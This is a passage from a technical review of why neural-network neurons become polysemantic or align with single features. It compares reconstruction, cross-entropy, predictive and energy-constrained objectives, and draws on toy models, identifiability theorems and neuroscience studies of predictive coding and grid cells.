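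When two features land on the same neuron, they have opposite signs half the time. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each has a probability of 1/(2m) of sharing a neuron with opposite signs, so the expected number of neurons shared this way is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons, 16 with 1,024, and 4 with 4,096. Simulations over this range of widths gave numbers close to the formula.

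Doubling the width thus only halves the expected number of shared neurons. For that number to fall below one, a layer needs more than n²/4 neurons for n features, which is about 16,000 for 256 features and 250 billion for a million. But a much smaller width is enough to make shared neurons few relative to features. With ten times as many neurons as features, the formula predicts that the number of shared neurons will be only about 2.5% of the number of features. Most features would then have their own neuron, which would be good enough for many purposes.

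*What Causes Polysemanticity?* also finds incidental polysemanticity with noise in the neurons, so the L1 penalty isn't the only possible cause. The demonstration above depends on linear hidden units, which can carry two features with opposite signs, unlike ReLU neurons without a bias. It also depends on each input containing only one feature, so that shared neurons never cause an error. If features sometimes occurred together, the resulting errors might push some of the pairs onto separate neurons, though only weakly if the features were rare.

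## How the loss decides whether a neuron serves one feature or several

Most of the toy networks so far learned to reproduce features of their input, with squared error as the loss. Classifiers and language models learn to output the right label or the next token, usually with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The change of loss affects both which features are worth representing and whether a neuron should specialise in one of them.

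### What reconstruction and task losses reward

Under squared error, leaving an independent property out of a reconstruction adds that property's variance to the loss. Suppose photographs vary independently in brightness (variance 100) and in the contrast of fine stripes (variance 1). A single linear unit that stores brightness leaves an error of 1, while one that stores stripe contrast leaves an error of 100. But if the task is to tell zebras from horses, the stripes determine the label and brightness doesn't help.

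Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how much the goals of reconstruction and classification differ on real photographs. They removed some directions of variation from every image in TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, and trained a classifier on what remained. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy when trained on the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when trained on the lowest-variance directions, which account for only 20%.

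They also prove, for linear networks, that one code of K units can be best for both losses only if the K strongest patterns of variation in the images match the K strongest in the labels. None of their datasets met this condition exactly. The match was close for pictures without backgrounds, even with few units, and poor for realistic photographs. So a classifier may have no use for many of the elements that sparse coding would learn from the same images. (A network that forecasts its own sensory input falls somewhere between the two cases.)

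A task loss also lets a network merge inputs that require the same output. Suppose spaniels and beagles produce orthogonal patterns of length one, and a single binary unit fires for both. The best reconstruction this unit can provide is the average of the two patterns, which leaves a squared error of ½ on each input. But if the task is only to label both as "dog", the merged unit works as well as two separate ones.

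"Dog" is a good feature, so the neuron is still easy to interpret after this merger. Other mergers would look stranger. For example, a network that decides when a car should brake could use one neuron for pedestrians, red lights and fallen branches. One could call that neuron polysemantic or say that it represents a reason to brake. Either way, separating the three would not lower the braking loss.

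### One neuron and four features

Merging can lower the loss even when the inputs call for different outputs. In a small example from Bricken and colleagues, a language model has one binary neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model can learn one set of output probabilities for when the neuron fires and another for when it doesn't.

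If the neuron fires only for A, then when it fires the model predicts token A with certainty and the loss is zero. When the neuron is silent, which is three quarters of the time, the other three tokens are equally likely, so the right one gets a probability of ⅓ and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether or not it fires, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore has a lower loss with the polysemantic neuron.

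Under squared error, by contrast, a neuron for A alone and a neuron for A and B give the same average loss. Let the target be a list of four numbers, 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, and let the loss be the sum of the squared errors. With a neuron for A alone, the silent prediction is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). It misses the right token by ⅔ and two wrong ones by ⅓ each, so the loss is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = ⅔. The neuron is silent three quarters of the time and the loss is zero otherwise, so the average is 0.5. With a neuron for A and B, the prediction always misses two tokens by ½ each, so the average is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5.

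| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 |

In the cross-entropy column, the neuron lowers the loss by exactly the information its firing carries, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the share of inputs on which it fires. This reduction depends only on q, not on what the neuron fires for, and is largest when q is one half.

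Bricken and colleagues conclude that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Later layers can mostly tell features in superposition apart, but in this example A and B produce the same signal, so no later layer can distinguish them. They think the same reasoning applies to very sparse layers in general, because even if only one neuron is allowed to be active at a time, each neuron can still lower the loss by firing for several features. This would explain why their models stayed polysemantic under that restriction.

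They expect squared error to be less of a problem, since the monosemantic solution can then have an equal or even lower loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found such ties in trained networks with more neurons than features. The task was to recover 512 rare features from a 64-dimensional mixture of them, using 1,024 ReLU neurons and squared error. Networks trained at different learning rates ended at the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons and others mostly monosemantic ones. At the highest learning rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one neuron that responded almost exclusively to them. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks also had lower losses.

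### Changing the assumptions

The four-feature example is very small, and its result depends on several assumptions.

One is that the features are equally common. Suppose A is more common than the other three, which remain equally common among themselves.

| Frequency of A | Cross-entropy, A alone | Cross-entropy, A and B | Squared error, A alone | Squared error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
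| 30% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Under squared error, the monosemantic neuron has the lower loss whenever A is more common than the other features. Under cross-entropy, it does only when A occurs in more than 40% of inputs. Few features of text or photographs are nearly that common. With 1,000 equally common features, a neuron for one of them lowers the cross-entropy by 0.008, while a neuron for 50 of them lowers it by 0.20.

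The example also has no sparsity penalty. Suppose we include one that adds λ to the loss whenever the neuron fires. Under squared error, any λ between 0 and 1 breaks the tie in favour of a neuron for a single feature, however many features there are, because that neuron fires least often. If λ is above 1, the best neuron never fires. Sparse coding uses a similar combination of squared error and a sparsity penalty.

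Under cross-entropy, the penalty on firing has to outweigh the information lost by firing less often. With four features, the best neuron is monosemantic only if λ is between 0.52 and 2.25. With 1,000 features, λ has to be between about 6.5 and 7.9. A penalty can therefore make the neuron monosemantic, but the right strength depends on how rare the features are, and real features differ in frequency by large factors. The penalty also controls only how often the neuron fires, not how many features share it. With λ at 7, which suits features that occur once in a thousand inputs, a neuron for 900 unrelated features that each occur once in a million would do just as well.

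The problem is worse for a neuron with graded activations, such as a ReLU neuron. Its activation could be 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. The output layer can give each token a score that rises with the activation at a different rate, so that a different token scores highest at each level. With large enough weights, the cross-entropy gets arbitrarily close to zero, even though the neuron responds to three features and represents the fourth with an activation of 0. Under squared error with a linear output, every non-constant response pattern still has a loss of 0.5.

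With enough neurons, the task loss no longer favours polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't favour single-feature neurons either. Two binary neurons have four combined states, enough to identify four features, with each neuron firing for two of them. Four neurons can each represent one feature, but the loss is just as low if each fires for every feature except one, because the output weights can undo the mixture.

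An activity penalty can then favor some codes over others. Four neurons that each fire for one feature average one active neuron per input, while four that each fire for all but one feature average three. The two-neuron code also averages one, however, so the penalty doesn't separate it from the aligned code with four. The code with the lowest penalty gives three of the features a neuron each and represents the fourth by having no neuron fire, which is close enough to alignment for most purposes.

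### What a classifier's loss can recover

A group of theorems suggests that, up to a point, a realistic task with many classes and continuous properties determines more about the hidden layer than a task with four tokens does. The theorems concern *latent variables*, the underlying quantities that generate the data, such as an object's size and position.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a classifier can recover such variables up to a linear map. That is, the activations just before the output layer equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the true variables. The theorem assumes that:

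- the d latent variables form a point on a sphere;
- every class is equally common and has a centre on the sphere, with its examples scattered around the centre in a bell-shaped pattern that is equally wide for all classes;
- the centres are spread out enough that the differences between them cover all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes;
- different latent values never produce the same input;
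- the network has d units before a linear output layer, can compute any continuous function, and reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy.

The proof is short. At the lowest cross-entropy, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of classes a and b then gives

β (w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

Here z is the list of latent variables and h(z) the resulting activations. The v's are the class centres, the w's are the output weights, κ sets how tightly examples cluster, and β is a scale factor. The right-hand side is linear in z, the equation holds for every pair of classes, and the differences between centres cover every dimension, so h must also be linear in z.

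In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues with 5 latent variables and 100 classes, a linear decoder explained 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% when the examples of each class clustered very tightly. They also trained image classifiers to name an object's category, then decoded other properties from the classifiers' activations. In one dataset, the correlation between the decoded and true values of one position coordinate was 0.90, compared with 0.28 when they decoded it from the pixels. Classifiers therefore keep more information than their labels require, which weakens the contrast with reconstruction. A task loss neither rewards nor penalises information that is irrelevant to the label. Some of the improvement over pixels may come from the architecture rather than the training.

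Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are demanding. Real classes are rarely equally common, and some properties, such as an object's orientation, don't fit on the assumed sphere. The theorem is still useful for the question of neurons because even in the favourable case it describes, the latent variables need not match single neurons. As with the earlier rotation of a linear layer, the output weights can undo a mixture of the features without changing any prediction. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every invertible linear mixture.

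The problem also arises with losses other than cross-entropy. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) considers every way of splitting one fixed predictor into a hidden representation and an output stage. The predictor determines a property of the representation only if all the allowed splits share that property. For example, it doesn't determine whether the representation contains irrelevant information, because adding a neuron that carries such information, with an output weight of zero, changes none of the predictions. It also doesn't determine whether neurons align with features when the output stage can undo a mixture of those features. In that case, accuracy can't provide evidence for alignment, so the evidence has to come from the architecture, the penalties, the training process or direct measurement of the neurons.

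Cross-entropy is compatible with aligned neurons under suitable constraints. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study nonnegative latent variables that are usually small, following an exponential distribution within each class. They assume that the network has as many neurons as latent variables, that activations are nonnegative, and that the variance of activity within each class is fixed. Many networks reach the lowest cross-entropy under these conditions, and in those with the smallest average squared activation, each neuron represents one latent variable.

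This matches their experiments, in which ReLU networks trained on such data slowly converged to aligned neurons. Networks with linear outputs, or with latent variables on a sphere, kept mixed neurons, even though a linear decoder could recover the variables almost perfectly in every case. As in Dorrell and colleagues' similar result for non-negative neurons with an energy penalty, the constraints on activity cause the alignment.

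Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is generally nonlinear when a layer has fewer neurons than there are independent combinations of latent variables that affect the label. In tests with eight such combinations, nonlinear encoders had a lower loss than linear ones with two, four and six neurons, and the difference disappeared at eight. A narrow layer may therefore not preserve the latent variables even up to a linear map.

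### When sparse task heads select neurons

Lachapelle and colleagues make the best case that task training can align neurons with features. They consider a network that performs many tasks with one shared encoder. Each task has its own linear *head*, the output weights that turn the shared activations into that task's answer. Their main assumption is that each task depends on only a few features, and that which features matter varies by task.

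Suppose the features are size and colour, and some tasks depend only on size and others only on colour. Every head needs one nonzero weight if each feature has its own neuron, but two if the neurons carry size plus colour and size minus colour. Without a constraint on the heads, both arrangements fit equally well. If training limits each head to no more neurons than its task has relevant features, here one, only the arrangement with a separate neuron for each feature can fit every task.

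Their theorem makes this precise for an encoder with as many neurons as features and an unlimited supply of tasks. If such an encoder fits all the tasks perfectly with heads that sparse, it must have one feature per neuron, up to order and scale. The features don't have to be independent or rare, which is an advantage over the arguments based on activity, but the tasks have to vary in two ways.

First, the weights on features must not follow a fixed pattern across tasks. If every task that uses size and colour used their sum, one neuron for the sum would be enough for all of those tasks.

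Second, for any feature, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the other features. Suppose every task that depends on colour also depends on size. A neuron could then carry colour plus some size without any head needing more neurons, because any head that uses this neuron also uses the pure size neuron and can subtract the extra size component. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without this second condition, some groups of features would stay mixed and the rest would separate.

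They tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with known factors. Each task was to predict a weighted sum of a few factors, and an L1 penalty kept the heads sparse. For some penalty strengths, the neurons matched the factors closely, even when the factors were strongly correlated. An alternative without sparse heads, which used independent component analysis to separate the factors afterwards, did much worse under strong correlation.

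This is good evidence that sparsity can align neurons with features in a task-trained network. But the sparsity is in the outgoing weights, and the activations may be dense. Lachapelle and colleagues contrast their dense representation with the sparse codes of dictionary learning. To defend the argument from sparse coding with this result, one would have to replace the argument's central premise.

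An ordinary classifier partly resembles their setting because each class has its own row of output weights and could be treated as a separate task. But standard training doesn't make those rows sparse. The theorem also covers only linear heads, so it applies to the last hidden layer and not to earlier ones, whose activations pass through further nonlinear layers.

Sparse heads improve accuracy somewhat, but only in narrow conditions. In a simulation where 5% of the features mattered, aligned features with an L1 penalty on the head gave better predictions than mixed ones when there were very few training examples. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew. On miniImageNet, a benchmark for learning new classes from a handful of photographs, the heads could omit about 30% of the features without losing accuracy. No one knows the true features of those photographs, so the result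 doesn't show whether the neurons were aligned. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that researchers also can't find the right penalty strength by checking predictions on new data, because a network with mixed neurons can predict just as well.

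## Networks trained to predict sensory input or to choose actions

A network that predicts the next frame of a film needs a lot of detail about its input, as an autoencoder does, because its target is a picture. But it can drop any detail that doesn't help the prediction, as a classifier can. Neuroscientists have trained such networks to find out why cells in the sensory cortex respond as they do. In one case they also trained a sparse coding model on the same data, which is probably the most direct comparison between sparse coding and a task-trained network.

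### Predicting the next frame

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, trained networks with one hidden layer on films of wildlife and recordings of natural sounds. The visual network received seven frames of a 20 × 20 pixel patch, covering 280 milliseconds, and predicted the next 40-millisecond frame. The auditory network received 200 milliseconds of sound, split into 32 frequency bands, and predicted the next 15 milliseconds. Each hidden unit applied an S-shaped nonlinearity to one weighted sum of its inputs. The sparse coding model instead reconstructed its clips, and a solver found its coefficients.

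Both models learned oriented strokes from the films, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. In the prediction network, Gabor functions fit 1,205 of the 1,600 hidden units well. A layer that computes its activations in one pass, with no penalty on activity, can therefore have units that each respond to one simple pattern. The evidence for this selectivity is unusually complete because each unit receives the pixels directly, so its incoming weights determine everything it responds to and weaker triggers can't be overlooked.

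The two models differed in timing. Cells in the visual and auditory cortex respond most strongly to very recent input, and auditory cells typically show a brief excitation followed by a longer inhibition. The prediction networks reproduced both patterns, whereas the sparse coding elements mostly stretched across the whole time window or rose and fell symmetrically around some moment within it. They differed because a reconstruction loss counts errors in every frame of the clip equally, but the latest frames are the most useful for predicting the next one.

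For the prediction network, Singer and colleagues chose the number of units and the penalty strength that gave the lowest error on held-out clips. They had no such independent criterion for sparse coding, so they chose the overcomplete version whose elements most resembled real neurons, using a numerical measure for sound and their own judgement for vision. This should have helped sparse coding in a comparison with the brain, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain its symmetric timing. However, they compared the cells' receptive fields with sparse coding's basis functions, not with its receptive fields.

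They also trained the auditory network with 55 combinations of settings. The versions that predicted better had units more like real auditory neurons (r² = 0.8). They found no comparable relation for sparse coding between reconstruction accuracy and resemblance to real neurons.

### A penalty on weights instead of activity

The prediction networks had an L1 penalty on their incoming and outgoing weights. It encouraged sparse weights, not the sparse activations that the transfer argument is about.

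Such a penalty can separate patterns. Suppose one pattern is an edge on the left of a patch, another is a texture on the right, and the absolute weights needed to detect each add up to 10. If each of two units detects one pattern, the total is 20. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, as in the earlier two-neuron example, each unit covers both patterns at 0.71 times their strength, and the total rises to 28. Separate units have the lower penalty however often the patterns occur, even if they always occur together, because the penalty doesn't depend on activity.

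The result reverses when the patterns cover the same pixels. If all their weights have the same magnitude and their signs match at half the pixels, rotation lowers the total from 20 to 14. A penalty on incoming weights therefore favours units that each cover a small part of the input. This produces single-feature units only if the features occupy small, separate parts of the input, as edges in a photograph do.

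The networks roughly matched this calculation. When the penalty was weaker than the one that gave the best predictions, the visual fields became longer and less localised, and most of the auditory fields lost any clear structure. When it was stronger, both kinds shrank towards small spots. Hidden units with ReLU and S-shaped nonlinearities gave similar fields, but with linear hidden units, the visual network that predicted best learned grid-like patterns that filled the whole patch.

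Laurenz Wiskott, one of the article's reviewers, suspected that prediction alone was not enough, and that the nonlinearity and the weight penalty were implicitly adding a sparseness or independence objective. In response, Singer and colleagues measured the sparseness of each trained network's hidden activity (higher values mean sparser activity). The visual network that predicted best scored 0.25, while the others ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The auditory network that predicted best scored 0.58, in a range from 0.42 to 0.69. Better prediction did not consistently go with sparser activity.

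This is good evidence that the networks were not equivalent to sparse coding models. Sparse activity could still have played a smaller role, since none of the networks had completely dense activity and the weight penalty changed several things at once.

In the auditory network, the penalty reduced the effective width of the layer by driving the weights of most hidden units close to zero, which left only 167 of 1,600 active. The input had 1,280 values, so the layer was nominally overcomplete but had far fewer active units than input dimensions. If natural sounds contain more than 167 features useful for prediction, some units had to represent more than one feature, or the layer had to leave some features out.

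### Where coding for the future conflicts with coding the past

Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, treat several of these objectives as cases of one problem: finding the response to a noisy stimulus over time that would carry the most useful information, given limits on the neuron. According to *Phase transitions in when feedback is useful* (2021), the framework has three dimensions: the capacity of the channel, how much information about the past it retains, and the moment that the response should carry information about. Moving that moment from the past to the future changes the best code.

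Suppose the brightness of a scene is the sum of a slow drift and a flicker that is random in every frame. A code for the past has to represent both, and it can save capacity by leaving out whatever earlier responses already conveyed. Its successive responses are then only weakly correlated. A code for the future can leave out the flicker, because knowing it doesn't help to predict the next frame. The code then represents only the drift, which changes little from one frame to the next, so its successive responses are more correlated than successive brightness values are.

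Chalk and colleagues find that efficient coding of the past always removes correlations when noise is low, while predictive coding may remove or add them, depending on the stimulus. On naturalistic films, the two objectives led to qualitatively different motion tuning and different levels of response sparsity.

The last result complicates the transfer argument, because in this framework both how sparsely neurons respond and what they respond to depend on the code's purpose.

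### One architecture with different objectives

The 2018 comparison changed both the objective and the architecture. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied the objective. They trained four copies of a *recurrent* network, in which hidden units also receive the layer's own activity from the previous time step, on natural films. One copy predicted the next frame, one removed noise from the current frame, one filled in missing patches, and one, a sparse autoencoder, reconstructed the frame while keeping its hidden activity low.

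One test measured how well each network's hidden activity predicted the responses of neurons in mouse V1 to films. Another measured how well the connections between units matched known patterns in V1, where, for example, cells with the same preferred orientation tend to connect to each other. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Objective | Match to V1 responses | Match to V1 connections |
|---|---|---|
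| Predict the next frame | 0.242 | 0.68 |
| Remove noise | 0.222 | 0.49 |
| Fill in missing patches | 0.187 | 0.48 |
| Reconstruct with sparse activity | 0.206 | 0.25 |

Prediction gave the best match on both measures, although its lead over noise removal in matching responses was not statistically significant. The sparse autoencoder had by far the worst match to V1's connections. VGG-19, a deep classifier trained on labelled photographs, predicted the V1 responses better than any of the four, with a score of 0.296. A network can therefore resemble the visual cortex without being trained on an objective defined on the input alone, and the resemblance is a poor guide to which objective the brain uses.

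The objective also changed what single units preferred. In the prediction network, 24% of units preferred an orientation and 57% preferred a direction of motion. In the network that filled in missing patches, 97% preferred an orientation. These units are selective in the neuroscientist's sense that they respond more to some gratings than to others, but responding to only one feature is a stricter standard. In a test that bears on this standard, Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues showed the prediction network a repeating pattern and then broke it. Fewer units responded only to the unexpected stimulus (5.7%) than to both the unexpected and the expected one (9%). When they left a stimulus out instead, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%.

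*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) describes a later model that stacks three predictors. The first group of 800 ReLU units predicts the next video frame, the second predicts the activity of the first, and the third predicts the activity of the second. Activity in a higher group can also influence the group below it. The L1 penalty again applies to weights. After training, all 800 units in the first group were active, but only 97 in the second and 42 in the third.

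Units in the first group generally had fields like Gabor functions. Units in the higher groups mostly showed little spatial structure when the researchers averaged the random images that activated them. Those units may still have had a clear meaning, because averaging works badly for units whose response is far from linear. But the evidence for simple, nameable units comes from the group closest to the pixels. The full model resembled the visual pathway more closely than the alternatives the researchers tested, but this resemblance, too, is in tuning to gratings and films.

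### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

The best-developed theory of why units in a task-trained network might each represent one variable comes from Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. It relies on two properties of biological neurons rather than on sparsity. Firing rates cannot be negative, and firing takes energy, which they measure by the sum of squared activations.

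Their first theorem concerns a layer whose activations are weighted sums of several task variables plus a bias for each neuron. The variables are independent, have zero mean and equal variances, and range from −a to a. The activations must be non-negative, and their total variance is fixed so that the layer can't save energy by having no activity. In the layers with the lowest average energy, each neuron responds to at most one variable.

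Like the proof of the related theorem by Dorrell and colleagues, this proof relies on a mixed neuron needing a larger bias. For example, if two variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that carries only the first needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. A neuron that computes 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second can fall as low as −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4. Two aligned neurons have a total average energy of 2.67, while the pair rotated to give these weights has the same variance but an energy of 4.59.

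This alignment is weaker than one neuron per feature, because several neurons may carry the same variable. But the theory rules out neurons that mix variables, which is what matters most for interpreting them.

A second theorem does not assume that the layer has direct access to the variables. Instead, the data are a linear mixture of them, and a linear output must predict the data exactly. The theorem also requires the mixture to keep the variables at right angles and equally strong, and it fixes the sum of the squared output weights. Whittington and colleagues point out that a random mixture of a few variables into many observations roughly satisfies the first condition.

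The researchers tested the idea on networks that received a mixture of six independent variables and had to output another mixture of them. In shallow linear networks, each neuron represented a single variable when all the constraints were applied, but neurons mixed the variables when any or all of the constraints were removed. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the variables when the data were a linear mixture. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated the variables. They attribute this to the early layers having to undo the nonlinearity first, and say the theory applies once activity has become a roughly linear function of the variables.

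Whittington and colleagues also report that sparsity constraints did not separate the variables, and conclude that a ReLU helps because it prevents negative activity, not because it makes activity sparse. This is direct evidence against the second step of the transfer argument, at least for such data. But sparse coding relies on each cause being absent most of the time, and the six variables were spread evenly over their ranges. An L1 penalty should therefore not be expected to do well on this data.

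### Which combinations of values occur

The best code depends mainly on which extreme values occur together, so the theory does not require the variables to be independent. Dorrell and colleagues give a sufficient condition, *extreme-point independence*. Two variables meet it if each can still reach its minimum when the other is at its highest value, and also when the other is at its lowest. If every pair meets this condition, the code with the lowest energy gives each variable its own neurons, even if the variables are correlated. The result extends to variables with more than one dimension, such as an angle on a circle.

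The position and velocity of a swinging pendulum fail this condition. The pendulum is momentarily still at either end of its swing, so the two can't reach their extremes at the same time. They are nevertheless uncorrelated over a full swing.

Suppose position and velocity are each scaled to run from −1 to 1, so that together they trace a circle. Position falls as low as −1, so a neuron for position needs a bias of 1. An equal mixture of position and velocity, with weights of 0.71 each, also falls no lower than −1, so a neuron for the mixture needs the same bias. Every rotation of the two neurons has the same energy, so the aligned one has no advantage. If position and velocity could take all combinations of values in this range, the mixed neuron would need a bias of 1.41.

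In control tasks, variables such as a joint's position and speed, or a car's speed and the sharpness of its turn, often limit each other. Two networks with the same architecture and penalties could therefore differ in whether their neurons separate such variables, simply because one was trained on a wider range of combinations.

### A correction for nonlinear codes

The second theorem, as published, did not explicitly assume that activations are a linear function of the variables, and without that assumption its conclusion is false. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error. The corrected version by Whittington and colleagues includes a counterexample with two variables, e₁ and e₂, and four neurons. Two neurons carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and the other two carry those of (e₁ − e₂)/√2. No neuron needs a bias, because each is silent when its quantity has the wrong sign.

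All four neurons mix the variables, yet the layer's average energy is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code with the same total output weight. No non-negative code with that total has a lower average energy.

An aligned code can also split variables by sign. If the four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂, the energy is again 0.67. Once neurons can split a variable this way, the squared penalty is the same for every rotation, so it no longer favors alignment. The split requires more neurons than variables. With two neurons for two variables, exact linear prediction forces the code to be linear, and the theorem holds.

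An L1 penalty would break this tie, and which code it favours depends on how sparse the variables are. If both variables are always present and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mixed code has the lower penalty (0.94, compared with 1 for the aligned code). If each variable is absent 90% of the time, the aligned code has the lower penalty (0.10, compared with 0.14 for the mixed code). The penalties are equal when each variable is present 88% of the time. Feature sparsity can therefore favour alignment in the case where the energy argument fails, provided that the loss penalises the absolute values of the activations rather than their squares.

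ReLU networks did separate the variables in the simulations, and the correction doesn't change that. But it leaves those results without a proof, because a ReLU layer with spare neurons can use codes like the one in the counterexample.

### Places, objects and actions

Some cells deep in the brain respond to space in regular ways. A *grid cell* fires when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. An *object-vector cell* fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. Whittington and colleagues asked why the brain has these two kinds of cell instead of one kind that mixes both responses.

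The model learned an activation pattern for every location in a simulated room. From this pattern it had to predict the location, whether there was an object, and the correct action for approaching one. The loss also required each movement to change the pattern in a consistent way, which imitates *path integration*, the ability to track one's position from one's own movements. Its other terms included the penalties on squared activity and squared weights.

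Two populations of units formed when the network had ReLU activations and the objects changed places between contexts. Some units had grid-like fields that stayed the same wherever the objects were, and others fired at fixed positions relative to the objects. Without the ReLU, the units all looked alike, each with several shapeless patches of activity. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like fields shifted towards them, so each unit's activity depended on both space and objects. Selectivity in this model, which had no L1 penalty on activity, therefore depended on the non-negativity constraint and the range of situations in the training data.

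Even in the successful case, the units align with a variable only loosely. A grid-like unit carries information about space and not about objects, but it fires at many separate places, so we can't determine where the animal is from its activity alone. If each feature is taken to be a single place, such as the north-east corner, these units are polysemantic. Whittington and colleagues say that their theory explains which variables get separate neurons, but not how the neurons for one variable divide it up.

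Other groups have obtained grid-like units by training recurrent networks to path-integrate. Whittington and colleagues note that several such results, including those of Sorscher and colleagues, depended on additional biological constraints. Non-negative activity was important for getting hexagonal grids instead of square ones. Researchers dispute how much these networks explain. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2022 article by Schaeffer and colleagues titled *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, and a 2023 article whose title attributes path integration in virtual agents to "toroidal cells but not grid cells". If the second claim is right, the most recognisable units in a network may not be the ones that perform its task.

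### Networks that learn many tasks

Units also specialise in recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks at once, again alongside non-negativity. Whittington and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2019) and Driscoll and colleagues (2022) for the finding that units with a non-negative activation function divide into groups that serve particular tasks. But the units in such a group need not each represent one feature. A task may involve a remembered colour, a direction and a rule for choosing between two responses, and every unit in the group could mix all three.

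Some tasks need mixed units. Suppose an animal must press a lever when exactly one of two signals, a light and a tone, is present. Let each signal be 1 when present and 0 when absent. No weighted sum of a light neuron and a tone neuron gives the right answer in all four cases. With a third neuron that fires only when both signals are present, the answer is light plus tone minus twice the third neuron. If a researcher's list of features contains only "light" and "tone", the third neuron is mixed because it responds to both, though one could also count the combination as a feature in its own right.

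Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity* and have reported it in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for flexible decisions. One explanation is that a large population of randomly mixed neurons lets a simple linear readout compute almost any function of the inputs, which is useful when the brain must learn new responses quickly. The energy argument predicts the opposite kind of population. Whittington and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may come from the experiments. An animal that has practised a few types of trial thousands of times can treat each type as a separate category, but an animal that has to handle new combinations of familiar variables may do better with separate neurons for each variable.

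Their theory also predicts separate populations of neurons for categories that the output reads out individually. This prediction is more favourable to the argument from sparse coding, and they acknowledge that a sparsity constraint could also explain the separation. But it covers only categories that the task explicitly requires. If a network chooses between four movements, the prediction implies separate populations for those movements, but it gives no reason to expect a neuron devoted to each of the obstacles, goals and routes that led to the choice.

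## Hidden layers whose inputs are themselves learned

Sparse coding of photographs learns its dictionary from pixels, which stay fixed during training. A classifier's first layer also takes pixels as input, but each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and these change during training along with the later layer's own weights. In the stacked prediction network, clear edge detectors appeared mainly in the group of units closest to the pixels, so a result about a single layer trained on pixels may not hold for later layers.

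### What changes after the first layer

A first-layer neuron's incoming weights form a small picture, which determines what the neuron responds to. A deeper neuron has one weight for each neuron in the layer below, and these weights mean little unless we know what those neurons respond to. If a second-layer neuron's only input comes from a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, it will also respond to both. To respond to cats alone, it would have to combine inputs from several neurons, for example by subtracting the activation of one that responds only to cars.

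Later hidden layers can undo a mixture of features, just as output weights can. Let a be 1 when one feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and define b the same way for another feature. Suppose two neurons compute a + b and a − b + 1. Neither value is ever negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The next layer can recover a by adding the two activations, subtracting 1 and halving. It can recover b by subtracting the second activation from the first, adding 1 and halving.

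This shows only that such mixtures are possible. Training might still produce aligned neurons at every depth.

### Edge filters in the first layer

The evidence for alignment is strongest in the first layer. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, displayed the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet (Krizhevsky et al., 2012), an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The filters clearly included edge detectors like those that sparse coding learns. When Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the whole set, hardly any sign of edge detectors remained. The edge features therefore align with individual neurons, rather than just lying somewhere in the space that the filters span.

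However, this is only weak evidence about sparse coding. Independent component analysis, next-frame prediction and an autoencoder with an activity penalty had all produced edge filters, and here a loss on labels did too. If such different objectives lead to similar filters, the filters probably depend heavily on the statistics of photographs. A later layer receives inputs with different statistics, so this explanation may not apply to it.

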